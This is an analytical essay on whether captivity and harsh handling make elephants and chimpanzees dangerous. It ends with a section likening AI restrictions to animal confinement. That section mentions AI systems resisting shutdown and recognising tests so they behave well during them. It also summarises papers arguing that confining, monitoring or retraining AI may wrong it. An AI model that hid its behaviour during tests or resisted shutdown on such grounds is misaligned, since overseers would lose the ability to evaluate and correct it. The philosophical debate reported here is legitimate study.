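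Captive herds elsewhere are also mostly female. *Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus), Pig-Tailed Macaque (Macaca nemestrina) and Tiger (Panthera tigris)* reports that tourist venues in Thailand keep about four females for every male, and suggests that managers may prefer females because they are less likely to hurt visitors. Zoos and camps can also isolate an animal after its first attack, whereas a free bull in Nepal had 36 chances to attack people. A low rate of deaths caused by captive elephants may therefore reflect how well people choose and separate the animals, and reveal very little about how captivity affects any one of them.

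It is hard to correct for exposure, meaning the time people spend within an elephant's reach. A keeper might be within reach of a zoo elephant for two hours a day. For a free elephant in Nepal to be no more dangerous per hour, people would have to spend a combined total of about 43 hours a day within its reach. If "within reach" means a few metres, that total is wholly implausible, and free elephants must be far more dangerous per hour than captive ones.

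But an elephant can run a person down from much further away. Elephant country in Nepal has about 390 people per square kilometre, so an elephant crossing land of average density would have about 12 people within 100 metres and would accumulate 43 hours of exposure in about three and a half hours. If exposure means having a person within 100 metres, it could account for the entire difference between the two countries.

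However contact is defined, though, these two kinds are not equivalent. The elephant knew the American keeper, worked with the keeper in daylight and had been trained for years, whereas the Nepali farmer may have been a stranger shouting in the dark.

### Captive and wild elephants in Kerala

Comparing wild and captive elephants within one region avoids some of these problems. Kerala, in southern India, has both, and many of the captive ones appear in temple festivals. Wild elephants there killed 111 people in the five years to early 2025, and captive elephants killed 20, according to state assembly figures reported by the Indian news site Onmanorama (2025). Onmanorama also reported that elephants killed 629 people across India in 2023–24 alone, while tigers killed 378 between 2020 and 2024.

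Kerala has between 2,000 and 2,785 wild elephants, according to Kerala Kaumudi, a local newspaper. They therefore kill about 8 to 11 people per 1,000 elephant-years, a sixth to an eighth of the rate in Nepal. Death rates can evidently differ greatly between two populations of free Asian elephants, which is another reason not to attribute the difference between Nepal and America to captivity.

Captive elephants would kill people at the same rate as wild ones if Kerala had between 360 and 500 of them. With fewer, the captive rate would be higher. The actual number is probably not far from this range, because an activist group, the Heritage Animal Task Force, linked 308 captive elephants to violent incidents in 2015. The official figures therefore suggest that the two rates are broadly similar, with no twentyfold gap.

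The official figures may be badly wrong, however. A minister said captive elephants had caused three deaths in a period that included the 2014–15 festival season. The Task Force's secretary, V. K. Venkitachalam, replied that there had been ten since January 2015. He said all ten had been on newspaper front pages, according to the Deccan Chronicle. His group also counted 1,868 occasions when a captive elephant lost control, most involving festival elephants. If the later official count misses as many deaths as he alleged, captive elephants in Kerala would kill people at about three times the rate of wild ones.

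More recent reports raise the same suspicion. Captive elephants in Kerala killed nine people in 2024 and six more in the first two months of 2025, according to IPS News. If these figures and the assembly's total are all right, only about five people died in the rest of the five years. Covid restrictions kept many elephants out of festivals early in the period, which might explain part of the difference. If so, that would suggest that the number of deaths depends strongly on people's exposure to elephants.

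Counts of deaths from wild elephants are probably more complete, because the government compensates the victims' families. Comparing them with a less complete count will make the animals in that count look safer.

Even a threefold difference could have several explanations. A festival elephant stands among crowds, so it has many more people within reach than an elephant in a forest. Five of the ten people on Venkitachalam's list were mahouts, handlers who work beside the animals throughout their careers. The others included a vet, a driver and a vegetable vendor. But festivals also expose elephants to noise, restraint and strangers, any of which could make them more likely to attack. To separate these effects, researchers would have to record each elephant's working hours and who is near it, and compare the same elephant at a festival and at rest.

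### Captive and pet chimpanzees

The records for chimpanzees are poorer, and don't allow even a rough estimate of how often attacks happen. The primatologist Frans de Waal called attacks by captive chimpanzees "definitely common" in a 2009 Scientific American interview, *Why would a chimpanzee attack a human?* He said that in most attacks the chimpanzee bites off a finger through the bars of a cage. The victims are more often people the animal doesn't know well or people who aren't used to chimpanzees, but many experienced scientists have lost fingers too.

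Workplace-safety inspectors counted 30 incidents at Chimps Inc., a sanctuary in Oregon, from its opening in 1995 until their investigation about 22 years later, according to National Geographic (2018). That is more than one a year, but at least one was an escape rather than an attack. The count may also be incomplete, since former employees alleged that managers repeatedly ignored or played down their safety concerns.

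Records of incidents involving pets are longer but even less precise. *Incidents Involving Primates Kept as Pets*, compiled by the Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, lists over 300 in the United States since 1990, with injuries to 153 adults and 78 children. It mixes chimpanzees with marmosets, lemurs and many other species. Without knowing how many of each species are kept as pets, readers can't tell from the list whether a pet chimpanzee is more dangerous than one in a zoo.

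Individual cases show what happens when no barrier is in the way. Ivory (2007), in *Incidents & Attacks Involving Captive Chimpanzees*, describes five American incidents, including one from 2009 that a later update must have added. People were injured in three of them:

- In 1999 two chimpanzees escaped from their cage at a zoo in Salt Lake City and attacked two members of staff, injuring one severely.
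- In 2005 St. James and LaDonna Davis took a birthday cake to Moe, their former pet, at a Californian sanctuary. Two other males escaped from their cages and attacked the couple. St. James Davis lost an eye, parts of his face and all the fingers of one hand.
- In 2009 Travis, a 200-pound pet in Connecticut, attacked a friend of his owner. She lost both hands and had severe injuries to her face.

All three attacks were far worse than a bitten finger, and in all three the chimpanzee was out of its cage. So cage bars very likely reduce the harm a great deal, even if living in a cage makes chimpanzees more inclined to attack.

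The cases are much less useful for finding causes. After Travis's attack, people blamed Lyme disease, which he reportedly had, and Xanax, an anxiety drug his owner claimed to have given him that day. De Waal thought the drug could have contributed, but said it is often impossible to find out why a chimpanzee attacked.

The two chimpanzees that attacked the Davises did not include Moe, though his history would make lasting damage seem likely. A poacher killed his mother, he grew up as a pet, and the authorities removed him from the Davises' home after he bit off part of a woman's finger. Many captive chimpanzees have been isolated, lost their mothers or lived in small cages, so many attackers will have such a past even if it did not cause the attacks. Researchers would need to compare the attackers with similar chimpanzees that have never hurt anybody, as the Denver study did with dogs.

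### Free chimpanzees and children

*Attacks on Local Persons by Chimpanzees in Bossou, Republic of Guinea* (Hockings, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2010) records 11 attacks by free chimpanzees between 1995 and 2009. Ten were on children between 18 months and 12 years old. None died, but four had very serious injuries. De Waal's claim in the interview that truly wild chimpanzees don't attack people, because they are afraid of them, is therefore wrong as a general rule.

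Wilson and colleagues found no killings of chimpanzees by other chimpanzees at Bossou, yet chimpanzees there attacked children. This is good evidence that aggression within a species and danger to people can occur separately.

The attacks at Bossou happened on roads and paths and in fields, between March and October. Wild fruit is scarce for much of that time, and the chimpanzees raid more crops. In one case children had thrown stones at the animals, and in another a child was carrying bananas. Hockings and colleagues couldn't tell what had caused at least eight of the 11 attacks, partly because researchers saw only one. They strongly suspected that one bold male, Yolo, made most of the attacks between 2003 and 2007. If so, a few individuals account for much of the danger, as in Nepal.

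Some wild chimpanzees have treated children as prey. Near Kibale National Park in Uganda, chimpanzees severely injured or killed eight young children between 1994 and 1998, and ate parts of those they could carry away. *The Aggressive Apes?* (McLennan and Hockings, 2016) reports that researchers think one adult male was responsible for most or all of these attacks. The children's injuries resembled those of the monkeys that chimpanzees hunt. Frustration or bad treatment explains such attacks poorly, because a chimpanzee need not be angry with its prey to hunt it.

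More children have since died elsewhere in western Uganda. In *‘I am scared all the time’*, Quammen (2019) reports at least three deaths and about six injuries or narrow escapes around the town of Muhororo since 2014, while the local police put the deaths at six. In the village of Kyamajaka, where perhaps a dozen chimpanzees live in what remains of the forest, a large chimpanzee seized a two-year-old boy while his mother was fetching him water, and killed him.

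Habitat loss seems to be the main cause of these conflicts. The clearest case is Bulindi, another part of western Uganda, where people cleared much of the forest for farming. Chimpanzees there have attacked five children since 2006, and villagers told researchers that there had been no physical attacks before. The chimpanzees are still wild, but clearing the forest took away space and food and forced them to live close to people, some of whom throw stones at them or chase them with dogs. This is roughly what we would expect if bad conditions make chimpanzees attack.

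We would also expect this if the chimpanzees' temper had not changed, because hungry animals that come into gardens meet more children. Quammen reports that Bulindi's chimpanzees have higher levels of stress-related hormones, at least at some times of year, than chimpanzees in the nearby Budongo reserve. That fits the first explanation, but chimpanzees around Budongo have also attacked villagers' children, killing one.

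Later observations at Bulindi also count against a simple link between worse conditions and more aggression. Matt McLennan, the biologist who studies the chimpanzees there, left in 2008 and returned in 2012 to find most of the forest gone. According to Quammen, the chimpanzees had become bolder around women and children but somewhat less aggressive. They had also learned to eat more of the farmers' crops, and there were fewer adult males, so the change has several possible explanations. But if losing the forest had steadily made them more violent, they should have been most violent by then.

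### Losing the fear of people

Wild chimpanzees mostly attack small children, and very rarely a healthy man. At Bossou, a man was present at only one of the attacks, and he had a disability. In all five cases where an adult chased the chimpanzee, it stopped attacking. Captive chimpanzees have mauled adults, including zoo staff and a man visiting a sanctuary.

De Waal's explanation is that captive chimpanzees have learned that they are stronger than people. McLennan and Hockings similarly think that when formerly captive apes attack people after their release, they do so because they have lost their fear. On this account, captivity makes chimpanzees more dangerous by removing an inhibition against attacking people, not by making them frustrated, stressed or traumatised.

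The difference in victims between free and captive chimpanzees is weaker support for this than it seems, because some of the difference must come from who is nearby. Captive chimpanzees can most often reach the adults who clean their cages and bring their food, while village children in Africa fetch water and guard crops, often without an adult. In the list of incidents with pet primates, about a third of the injured were children.

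A better test would use wild chimpanzees that have lost their fear of people without ever living in a cage. Chimpanzees can lose this fear through habituation, in which researchers follow a community for years until it ignores them. In 2002 Frodo, a well-habituated male at Gombe in Tanzania, took a baby from a woman carrying it through the park, killed it and partly ate it. Bossou's chimpanzees are also well habituated. But habituation can't be necessary for such attacks, because a chimpanzee had killed a baby near Gombe before researchers began to habituate the animals there.

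The records from Bossou also can't show whether habituation leads to attacks. All 11 recorded attacks came after regular habituation efforts began in 1995, but researchers began recording attacks systematically that same year. The head research assistant remembered three attacks from before 1976, which nobody can now confirm.

Evidence from unhabituated chimpanzees is mixed. At Caiquene-Cadique in Guinea-Bissau, chimpanzees regularly cross roads and raid orchards, and women and children show little fear of them, but villagers had reported no attacks when Hockings and colleagues wrote. Research there had begun only that year, so attacks might have gone unnoticed. In Uganda's Hoima district, where people had threatened and persecuted the chimpanzees, the animals could be very aggressive. Local accounts of two attacks there suggested that someone had first speared the chimpanzee, struck it with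 a machete or set dogs on it. Because villagers know that the law protects chimpanzees, they have a reason to leave out their own part in an attack, so provocation may be more common than recorded.

If captive chimpanzees attack mainly because they have stopped fearing people, kinder treatment alone won't make them safe. Travis lived in a home, appeared in television commercials and drank wine from a glass. Living as a pet outside a chimpanzee group was abnormal, but his owner had not tried to keep him afraid. Keepers could try to restore the fear by threatening or hitting their animals, but the chimpanzees in Hoima suggest that this could backfire, as do Poco and Safari, rescued chimpanzees who still try to attack people in uniform. A barrier protects keepers whether a chimpanzee is frightened, angry or confident.

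## What happens when treatment changes

Zoo bulls and pet chimpanzees differ from their wild counterparts in many ways besides how people treat them. Comparing one animal before and after a change in its treatment avoids much of this problem. Its species, sex, genes and early life stay the same, so they can't explain why it behaves differently afterwards.

An animal's aggression can also change for reasons other than its treatment. The animal gets older, the seasons change, and a bull elephant may come into musth. People who change one part of an animal's life usually change several. How they pick the animal matters too. Suppose an elephant lunges at its keepers ten times in an average year, but the number varies by chance. If a zoo puts it in a new programme after a year with sixteen lunges, the next year's count will probably be closer to ten even if the programme does nothing.

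Researchers can allow for this by also following similar animals whose treatment stays the same:

effect of the change = fall in the treated animals − fall in the others

If lunges drop from sixteen to eight in the treated elephants and from sixteen to ten in the others, the new treatment accounts for only two of the eight lunges that disappeared.

### Dunda's move

The best-known change in how an American zoo handles elephants began at the San Diego Wild Animal Park, a reserve run by the same society as the San Diego Zoo. A year earlier, the park had made the news for a change that went badly.

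Dunda, an 18-year-old African elephant, had spent most of her life in a small herd at the zoo, where her keepers said they had never had any trouble with her. In February 1988 staff tranquillised her, chained her, walked her into a crate and drove her to the park. None of the keepers she knew went with her. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Zoo Official Says Wild Animal Park Trainers Injured Aggressive Elephant* that she then tried to slam her new keepers against a wall. They chained all four of her legs and hit her on the head. A handler who said he took no part told the paper that the beatings went on for four days and that colleagues commonly used axe handles on elephants that misbehaved (*Elephant Was Beaten 4 Days, Wild Animal Park Worker Says*). Alan Roocroft, who supervised the park's elephants, called the blows routine discipline and denied that anyone had used excessive force.

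If both groups of keepers were telling the truth, Dunda's temperament can't fully explain her aggression, because she had the same temperament at the zoo. But she had lost her herd, her keepers and her home on the same day, after a frightening journey, and any of these losses could have made her dangerous. Her aggression probably began before the beating, since the society's own investigator described the beating as a response to it. The two groups of keepers were also in a bitter dispute, so each had a reason to exaggerate.

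### The San Diego trials

The park's elephants lived under free contact, in which keepers share the elephants' space and rely on dominance, using a bullhook to enforce commands. In 1989 an independent consultant proposed training elephants the way marine parks had trained sea mammals since the 1960s. In this method, which became known as protected contact, keepers work from behind a barrier and use rewards, and the elephant can walk away.

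The pilot lasted 45 days and involved the park's two bulls, one African and one Asian. According to Priest, both responded well to the training, which went roughly as follows:

1. A keeper blows a dog whistle and gives the elephant food, until it learns that the whistle means food is coming. The whistle can then mark the exact moment when the elephant gets something right, even if the carrot arrives a little later.
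2. The keeper holds out a foam target. When the elephant touches it with the bridge of its trunk, the keeper whistles and pays.
3. The keeper moves the target and the elephant follows, so the keeper can bring it to the barrier or send it through a gate.
4. The elephant learns to put other parts of its body where people can reach them, for example by lifting a foot or pushing an ear through a port in the steel.
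5. It learns to hold the position, for at least three minutes when a keeper has to trim a foot.

An elephant that made a mistake got another try. It received its normal hay whether or not it cooperated, so keepers were not using hunger to force it. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) points out in a 2008 review of elephant training that withholding a treat, or walking away for a "time out", is technically punishment. Both are much milder than hitting an elephant with an axe handle.

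The second trial began in April 1991 and ran for six months. Shortly before it, the keeper Pam Orsi had died in free contact, which made the park more determined to find a safer method. (Priest dates her death to January, but the Los Angeles Times' *Elephants Kill Zookeeper at Animal Park* (1991) reported it as news in mid-March.) This time the trainers worked with both bulls and one cow of each species. The park's elephant managers considered these animals "worst cases" because of their temperament or aggression.

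The African bull, Chico, made the most striking progress. He was the only one of the park's 16 elephants that staff thought too dangerous for direct contact without tranquillisers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Taming Tamers*, after nine months of training he would put a front foot through a portal for grooming, press his face to an opening for eye medicine and offer an ear so that keepers could draw blood. Priest estimated that keepers had access to him nearly 100% of the time, and only slightly less when he was in musth.

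Keepers had taught the cows to move away from the hook, but now the cows had to walk up to a stick and touch it. They were wary at first, but every cow made the switch with a few hours of training spread over three weeks.

The park then sent all its elephant keepers to classes in learning theory, with written exams, and spent nearly $500,000 on new facilities. In October 1992 it began managing a large group of Asian elephants entirely by protected contact. The elephants accepted medical care and learned to wait in place while others had their turn. From April 1993 the park demonstrated the method to the public twice a day, and when Priest wrote his report the following year, no demonstration had been cancelled because the elephants refused to take part.

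These results seriously challenge the idea that an elephant must submit to a dominant human before people can care for it. Chico let people take his blood when nobody could force him to. This cooperation can also last. *A longitudinal exploration of protected contact and positive reinforcement training in elephants* (Wilson, Kelling and Perdue, 2026) revisited a group of elephants nearly 20 years after their keepers switched from free to protected contact. The elephants still complied with most requests, even after moving to a new exhibit.

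But a cooperative elephant can still be aggressive. It might offer its ear for apples every morning and still crush a keeper who stepped into its yard. Priest doesn't report how many charges, blows or threats there were before and after the change.

The trials are also a weaker test of ending harsh treatment than they first appear. Keepers had not handled the two bulls for years, so the bulls went from almost no contact with people to regular visits from people with carrots, rather than from punishment to reward. Only the cows went directly from the hook to the target, and Priest described many of the park's cows as already well trained and tractable. The training may have helped undo any lasting effects of old punishments on the bulls, but a bull that had never been punished might have enjoyed the carrots just as much.

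San Diego could have run a much better test. While the park was trying out protected contact, the zoo across town still allowed free contact with most of its elephants. If both had counted threats and lunges for a year before and a year after the change, the zoo's elephants could have served as the comparison.

### Was it the reward or the barrier?

Protected contact ends physical punishment, which might make an elephant less inclined to attack. It also puts a steel barrier between the elephant and the keeper, so injuries could fall even if the elephant were just as inclined to attack as before.

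A barrier also prevents accidents. Orsi was apparently caught between two fighting elephants, and kinder handling might not have saved her. But a barrier does not make an aggressive elephant harmless. In 2013, a zoo elephant in Missouri killed her manager as he leaned in between the bars (Associated Press, 2013).

To separate the two effects, a zoo would have to change one thing at a time. It could try rewards without a barrier, but experts disagree about whether keepers can safely manage elephants that way, and a trial could get a keeper killed. It would be easier to study facilities that use the hook with protected contact, as some American ones did, according to the AVMA's review. Researchers could record how often elephants swing at the bars when such a facility gives up the hook but keeps the barrier. This would test the hook's effect while keeping the keepers' exposure about the same.

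They should also count fights between elephants. San Diego's keepers had objected to the new method partly because they saw themselves as the herd's dominant members and referees. Roocroft worried about what would happen with nobody in the yard to restrain the animals. If he was right, the same change could make the keepers safer but the elephants more violent towards one another. The keepers had an interest in defending their skills, but their prediction was specific enough to check.

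Some zoos changed so much at once that it would be hard to tell which change caused even a well-documented improvement. When the Los Angeles Zoo introduced protected contact, it also rebuilt its elephant barn with skylights, a heated floor and hydraulic gates, let its four females wander in and out, and stopped chaining them all night. One keeper thought that Tara, an African female who had hated the dark old barn, was now "much less stressed" (Los Angeles Times' *A Giant Step to Safety* (1994)). She may well have been, but the daylight or the end of the chaining could have helped her more than the new way of handling.

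Stress hormones might be a rough substitute for a count of attacks. In *A preliminary analysis of the influence of handling method on adrenal activity*, Proctor and Brown (2015) measured cortisol in weekly blood samples from 112 female elephants over two years. Cortisol averaged 17.2 nanograms per millilitre in free contact and 16.1 in protected contact, a difference that could be due to chance. In their statistical model, only the facility where an elephant lived, one of 48, predicted its cortisol level.

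There are three problems with treating this as evidence that the handling method doesn't matter much. The separate averages for Asian and African elephants in free contact imply a combined figure of about 19.7, not 17.2, so something in the published numbers is wrong. Most of the free-contact elephants were Asian and most of the others were African, which makes the two groups hard to compare. The study also left out facilities that had changed their method within the past year, the ones that could have shown what happens to the same elephant when its handling changes.

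Even a better study would test the effect of coercion rather than captivity, because San Diego's elephants lived in the same park throughout and gained only the freedom to walk away from training sessions. If their aggression had disappeared, critics could have blamed harsh handling for it, but not confinement. If it had not changed, confinement might still have been the cause.

### Four bulls without tethers

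Managers of tourist camps in southern Africa commonly chain or tether elephants at night, partly because they fear that loose elephants will fight each other or become more aggressive towards handlers. In *Behaviour and Welfare Impacts of Releasing Elephants from Overnight Tethers*, Williams, Clark and colleagues (2022) filmed four bulls at a reserve near Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, that was ending the practice. The bulls had spent about 12 hours a night on four-metre tethers, and they moved into pens of 110 to 310 square metres. Two of them shared a pen.

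The researchers sampled three nights when the bulls were tethered, three about four weeks after the tethers were removed and three about eight weeks after. The bulls spent 20% of the night lying at rest when tethered and 50% in the first month without tethers. Stereotypy fell from 4% of observations to 2%, though with so few animals that could be chance. Despite fears of violence, the team recorded aggression in only two observations in all the footage, both of the same bull on one night in the second month.

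That night may have mattered more than it would seem from the count. The bull's pen-mate didn't lie down on any of the nights sampled that month, and Williams and colleagues suspected the two were no longer getting on.

The comparison is also slightly biased in favour of tethers, because tethered bulls could barely reach one another. Fights were almost impossible before the change and possible after it, which makes the near absence of fighting afterwards more encouraging. The team also reports no significant increase in aggression towards handlers, but that finding depends on what the staff noticed, because the cameras ran at night and the behaviours the team counted did not include attacks on people.

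Even before they were untethered, these bulls spent most of the day roaming 3,000 hectares, so they already had far more freedom than a zoo elephant. They also remained captive afterwards. The study gives managers some reason to think they can untie such animals without immediate trouble. It can't show whether years of tethering had made the bulls more aggressive, because they showed almost no aggression at any point.

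### Teaching chimpanzees to eat in peace

The AVMA's *Zoo animal welfare boosted by environmental enrichment, positive reinforcement training* (2002) reports the view of Gail Laule, a trainer who helped develop protected contact, that reward training reduces both fear and aggression. She has a stake in the method, but researchers have tested part of her claim on a group of captive chimpanzees that fought at mealtimes. *Using training to moderate chimpanzee aggression during feeding* (1994) found that reward training reduced aggression, threat displays and submission during feeding, but the group was no more peaceful than before at other times of day.

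This count, of a kind San Diego lacked, suggests that the chimpanzees had learned how to behave at meals without becoming gentler in general. If elephants learn in the same way, a bull that is calm at the training port may be no calmer in the yard than before. The finding also means that keepers can make a dangerous routine safer without first changing an animal's character or moving it.

### From single cages to groups

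Chimpanzees that leave laboratories, homes and circuses go through much larger changes. They often gain companions, space and a better diet, and people stop experimenting on them or making them perform. Kranendonk and Schippers (2014), in *A pilot study on the effects of a change in behavioural management*, also note that relocating retired laboratory chimpanzees changes several things at once. If such an animal improves, it is hard to know which change caused the improvement.

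In 2003, carers in Austria formed three groups from 18 former laboratory chimpanzees that had spent about 20 years in single cages. Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues recorded what each animal was doing every five minutes during three periods up to mid-2005. The table gives the percentage of these observations in which the animals behaved abnormally.

| | Late 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
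| All 18 chimpanzees | 10.7 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Ten that entered the laboratory at about one year old | 12.7 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| Eight that entered at three or four | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| All-male group (seven) | 14.3 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| First mixed group (five) | 9.4 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| Second mixed group (six adults) | 7.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The overall rise from 10.7% to 15.0% could be chance, but there is no sign of the steady fall one might hope for. The trend looks worst in the all-male group, where one animal, Max, accounts for about six of the fifteen extra percentage points. He repeatedly brought up his food and ate it again in 28% of observations in 2003 and 71% in 2005. The researchers also watched this group only until 12.30 p.m. in 2005, but until 5 p.m. in 2003. If chimpanzees bring up food more often soon after breakfast, the 2005 figure is too high.

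These figures begin after the chimpanzees had joined their groups. The researchers had earlier recordings of only six males, all of which had entered the laboratory very young. These six behaved abnormally in 20.7% of observations when alone. After the move into groups, the figure for males with that history was 13.7%. This difference, too, could be due to chance. Even the earlier recordings were made in a new building, a month or two after the animals had moved there. Nobody had taken comparable measurements in the laboratory, so the study can't show how much leaving it helped.

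The more severe behaviours did seem to lessen with company. Seven of the chimpanzees injured themselves, rocked, or did things such as treating one of their own legs as a playmate, and in six of them this behaviour disappeared over the two years. Some of it was rare to begin with, though, and a researcher who looks every five minutes could easily miss it if it continued. The males filmed alone had also sometimes swaggered and screamed with their hair on end, and none did so in a group. This is the closest the study comes to measuring aggression, but the team counted it as a stereotypy and did not report attacks on other chimpanzees or keepers.

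Stress hormones in the males' dung fell during the early months of group life, but their abnormal behaviour did not clearly decrease. So an animal can apparently become less stressed without losing the habits it picked up under stress. These data can't show whether aggression becomes a habit in the same way. If it does, an animal might take years to become safe after its keeper starts treating it well, and some animals might never become safe.

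Findings from a Spanish sanctuary for former pets and performers are more hopeful. Chen, Pipolo and colleagues (2024), in *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation*, watched ten chimpanzees there for 116 hours in the summer of 2023. The animals had been there for 8 to 22 years, and all lived in groups. On average, they spent 1.73% of their time on abnormal behaviour, and six of the ten spent less than 1%.

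Three chimpanzees, Coco, Cheeta and Victor, accounted for 81% of the abnormal behaviour. All three had lived in isolation from other chimpanzees and were adults when rescued, at 18, 29 and 24. The other two isolated chimpanzees, rescued at 3 and 10, behaved abnormally much less. Age at rescue made no difference among those that had lived with companions beforehand. Tom, for example, arrived at 26 and spent only 0.39% of his time on abnormal behaviour.

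Chen and colleagues conclude that long isolation does lasting damage and that companionship can largely prevent it. Their conclusion fits the work on isolated monkeys, but its statistical support comes from only ten animals. Only two of those with companions had arrived as adults, so a single disturbed newcomer could have changed the result. Coco and Cheeta had also been at the sanctuary for only 11 and 8 years, less time than any of the others, and might still be recovering.

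Nobody had measured the ten chimpanzees before their rescue, so the low figure of 1.73% doesn't show that good treatment worked. Some of these animals may never have been very disturbed. Comparing the figure with the 15% in Austria doesn't help much either, since the two teams used different lists of behaviours and the animals had different histories. The Spanish list also covered only things that chimpanzees do alone, so a chimpanzee that attacked its companions every day could have scored zero.

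The lack of a baseline is hard to avoid. *Habituation and resocialization of a former pet and entertainment chimpanzee* follows Suzie, aged 48, from her arrival at the same sanctuary in 2021, through a period alone in a rehabilitation enclosure, to her introduction to other chimpanzees. Even this careful study begins after she had left her old home. Researchers rarely get into the homes and circuses where chimpanzees live badly, and owners have little reason to keep records for them.

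Seres and colleagues (2001) followed captive chimpanzees for four years after keepers had merged two subgroups. Over that time, adults became aggressive towards one another more often, but after the first year the aggression was mostly mild. Each chimpanzee had more companions to quarrel with after the merger, so more quarrels don't necessarily mean worse tempers. The merger might therefore look like a success to someone who counted only serious fights, but not to someone who counted every incident.

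### Moorthy

Moorthy is a well-known example of a wild elephant who did not become more dangerous in captivity. He killed 21 people in southern India before his capture, according to Thomann (2021), in *India's born-again elephants repel four-legged rampages*. Officials in Kerala ordered his death after about half of the killings, but he crossed into neighbouring Tamil Nadu and killed ten more people. The authorities there refused to let anyone harm him, and in 1998 he went to the Theppakadu elephant camp for taming. His trainer, Kirumaran M., says that he has hurt nobody since and that a small child could safely hug him.

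Moorthy now works as a kumki, a trained elephant that drives wild ones away from villages. Mahouts bring the kumkis into camp each morning for a wash and release them into the forest each evening.

His case has one advantage over the San Diego trials, where protected contact reduced the time people spent within an elephant's reach. Moorthy's capture greatly increased that time, because handlers work right beside him with no barrier. If the trainer is right, attacks fell to nothing over 23 years even though close contact with people went up. Neither a lucky year nor a lack of opportunity could explain that, so Moorthy must have become far less likely to attack the people near him.

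The trainer's account is the weak point in this evidence because he is responsible for Moorthy and plainly fond of him, and Thomann gives no independent record of the elephant's behaviour in the camp. Taming may also have taught Moorthy to obey his handlers without making him safe around strangers. We can't tell from an elephant's behaviour whether it has stopped wanting to attack or has learned not to try.

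Even if Moorthy really is gentle, something other than captivity itself may have made him so. He was about 35 when he was caught and is now much older. The camp looks after him, and villagers no longer have a reason to chase him out of their crops. Kirumaran thinks wild elephants attack because they have lost their forests and are hungry. Ananda Kumar, of India's Nature Conservation Foundation, thinks an elephant that has killed somebody has probably gone through months of violent attempts to drive it away. He once saw a vet take nearly 100 bullets out of a dead elephant. If either explanation is true of Moorthy, capture may have calmed him by ending the hunger or violence that had made him dangerous.

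Moorthy's life would then support the critics' claim that hostile treatment makes elephants dangerous. But it would also suggest that a free elephant can suffer more of that treatment than a captive one, which counts against another part of their case. An elephant that spends every night in the forest also provides little evidence about life in a zoo yard.

If the trainer's account is accurate, Moorthy's case disproves the claim that captivity always makes an elephant more dangerous, but it doesn't show what captivity does to most elephants. Journalists are more likely to write about a killer that became gentle than to visit an elephant that nobody managed to tame. The same camp has since captured Sankar, who had killed at least three people, and was training him when Thomann visited. To find out how often capture calms such elephants, somebody would have to trace every one that India's forest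 departments have caught, including those that died in captivity and those that went on to kill their handlers.

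## Arguments about restricting AI systems

AI companies restrict their most capable systems in ways that resemble an elephant keeper's precautions. They test a new system inside a closed computing environment, monitor it, retrain it if it behaves badly, and can shut it down. They do this partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a system's goals match what people want (alignment).

Critics object to restricting AI systems on two grounds. Restrictions may wrong a system if it has interests, and they may make a system less cooperative and so create the danger they are meant to prevent. The second objection does not depend on the first, because a system that feels nothing might still resist shutdown in order to finish a task. A system might also suffer without ever resisting, just as the monkeys that Harlow's laboratory isolated longest mostly withdrew.

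### Confining a being we made

*Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) compares restricted AI systems with captive animals. It distinguishes between confining every system by default and confining particular systems on evidence that they are dangerous.

Zoos have used both general precautions and judgments about individual animals. Protected contact puts a barrier between keepers and every elephant, however gentle, whereas San Diego's staff had earlier singled out Chico as especially dangerous.

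Waiting for evidence before confining AI systems spares the harmless ones, but it depends on good tests. Suppose a developer has 100 systems, of which five are dangerous, and a test that catches four of the five but wrongly flags a tenth of the others. The developer would confine about 14 systems instead of 100 and leave one dangerous system free. If dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only one of the five, leaving four free. This is a realistic worry, because models in some studies have already recognised that they were being tested. Elephants are not suspected of behaving well to pass a test, so the argument for confining by default is stronger for AI systems.

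The case for relying on evidence is also stronger for AI systems than for elephants, because copies of an AI model are much more alike than individual elephants are. In Nepal, 37 bulls made three quarters of the attacks, and learning that one bull is harmless reveals little about the next. A developer with good evidence that a model is safe could relax the restrictions on every copy, although a mistake would also apply to every copy.

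Long, Sebo and Sims add that it may be wrong to create beings whom we must then confine. This point applies to a zoo that breeds elephants, and even more to an AI company, which chooses both whether to make a system and what kind to make. It doesn't apply to a sanctuary that takes in an orphaned elephant, because the elephant already exists and needs a home.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that, in 2080, builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. To test whether she is safe, the company makes her believe she has escaped and offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. She says she would prefer to leave the laboratory, but security measures stop her whenever she tries.

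Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma: creating her for such a life, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and giving her no political voice. They compare her confinement to that of an innocent prisoner. A pleasant prison with plenty of freedom inside would still be unjust, so giving Emma a bigger virtual world would not solve the problem.

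Giving Emma a lot of pleasure would not undo these wrongs, and pleasure for a later copy would do nothing for the ones the company deleted. Training her to love her work would not settle whether she consents, because her consent would come from the very process that needed it. If every company justifies building such minds by saying that a less ethical rival would otherwise build them first, together they will create the race that each uses as an excuse. Critics of captivity describe a similar loop, in which confinement causes the aggression used to justify it.

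The argument applies even if we are unsure whether Emma has interests. Her testing before release lasts about ten million years of subjective time. If there is only a 1% chance that she has interests like a person's, the testing is equivalent in expectation to treating someone who certainly has such interests this way for 100,000 years. Bradley and Saad don't claim that expected values should settle every moral question, but they point out that we would not let an airline impose risks of that size on people.

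Emma is an easy case because she is so much like a human. Bradley and Saad extend the argument to Antony, an imaginary near-future successor of today's AI models with several features that leading theories associate with consciousness. The comparison with a prisoner is weaker for Antony. Prison is bad for people partly because they want to be elsewhere, and Antony may not want that. Bradley and Saad reply that a mind very different from ours might suffer harms we can't imagine. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help a developer much in deciding which restrictions to drop.

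*AI Welfare Risks*, a summary of another paper in Philosophical Studies, makes a more limited case. It argues that near-future systems may have desires, and that restricting their behaviour or training them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, could harm them. It also argues that avoiding these harms conflicts only partly with safety.

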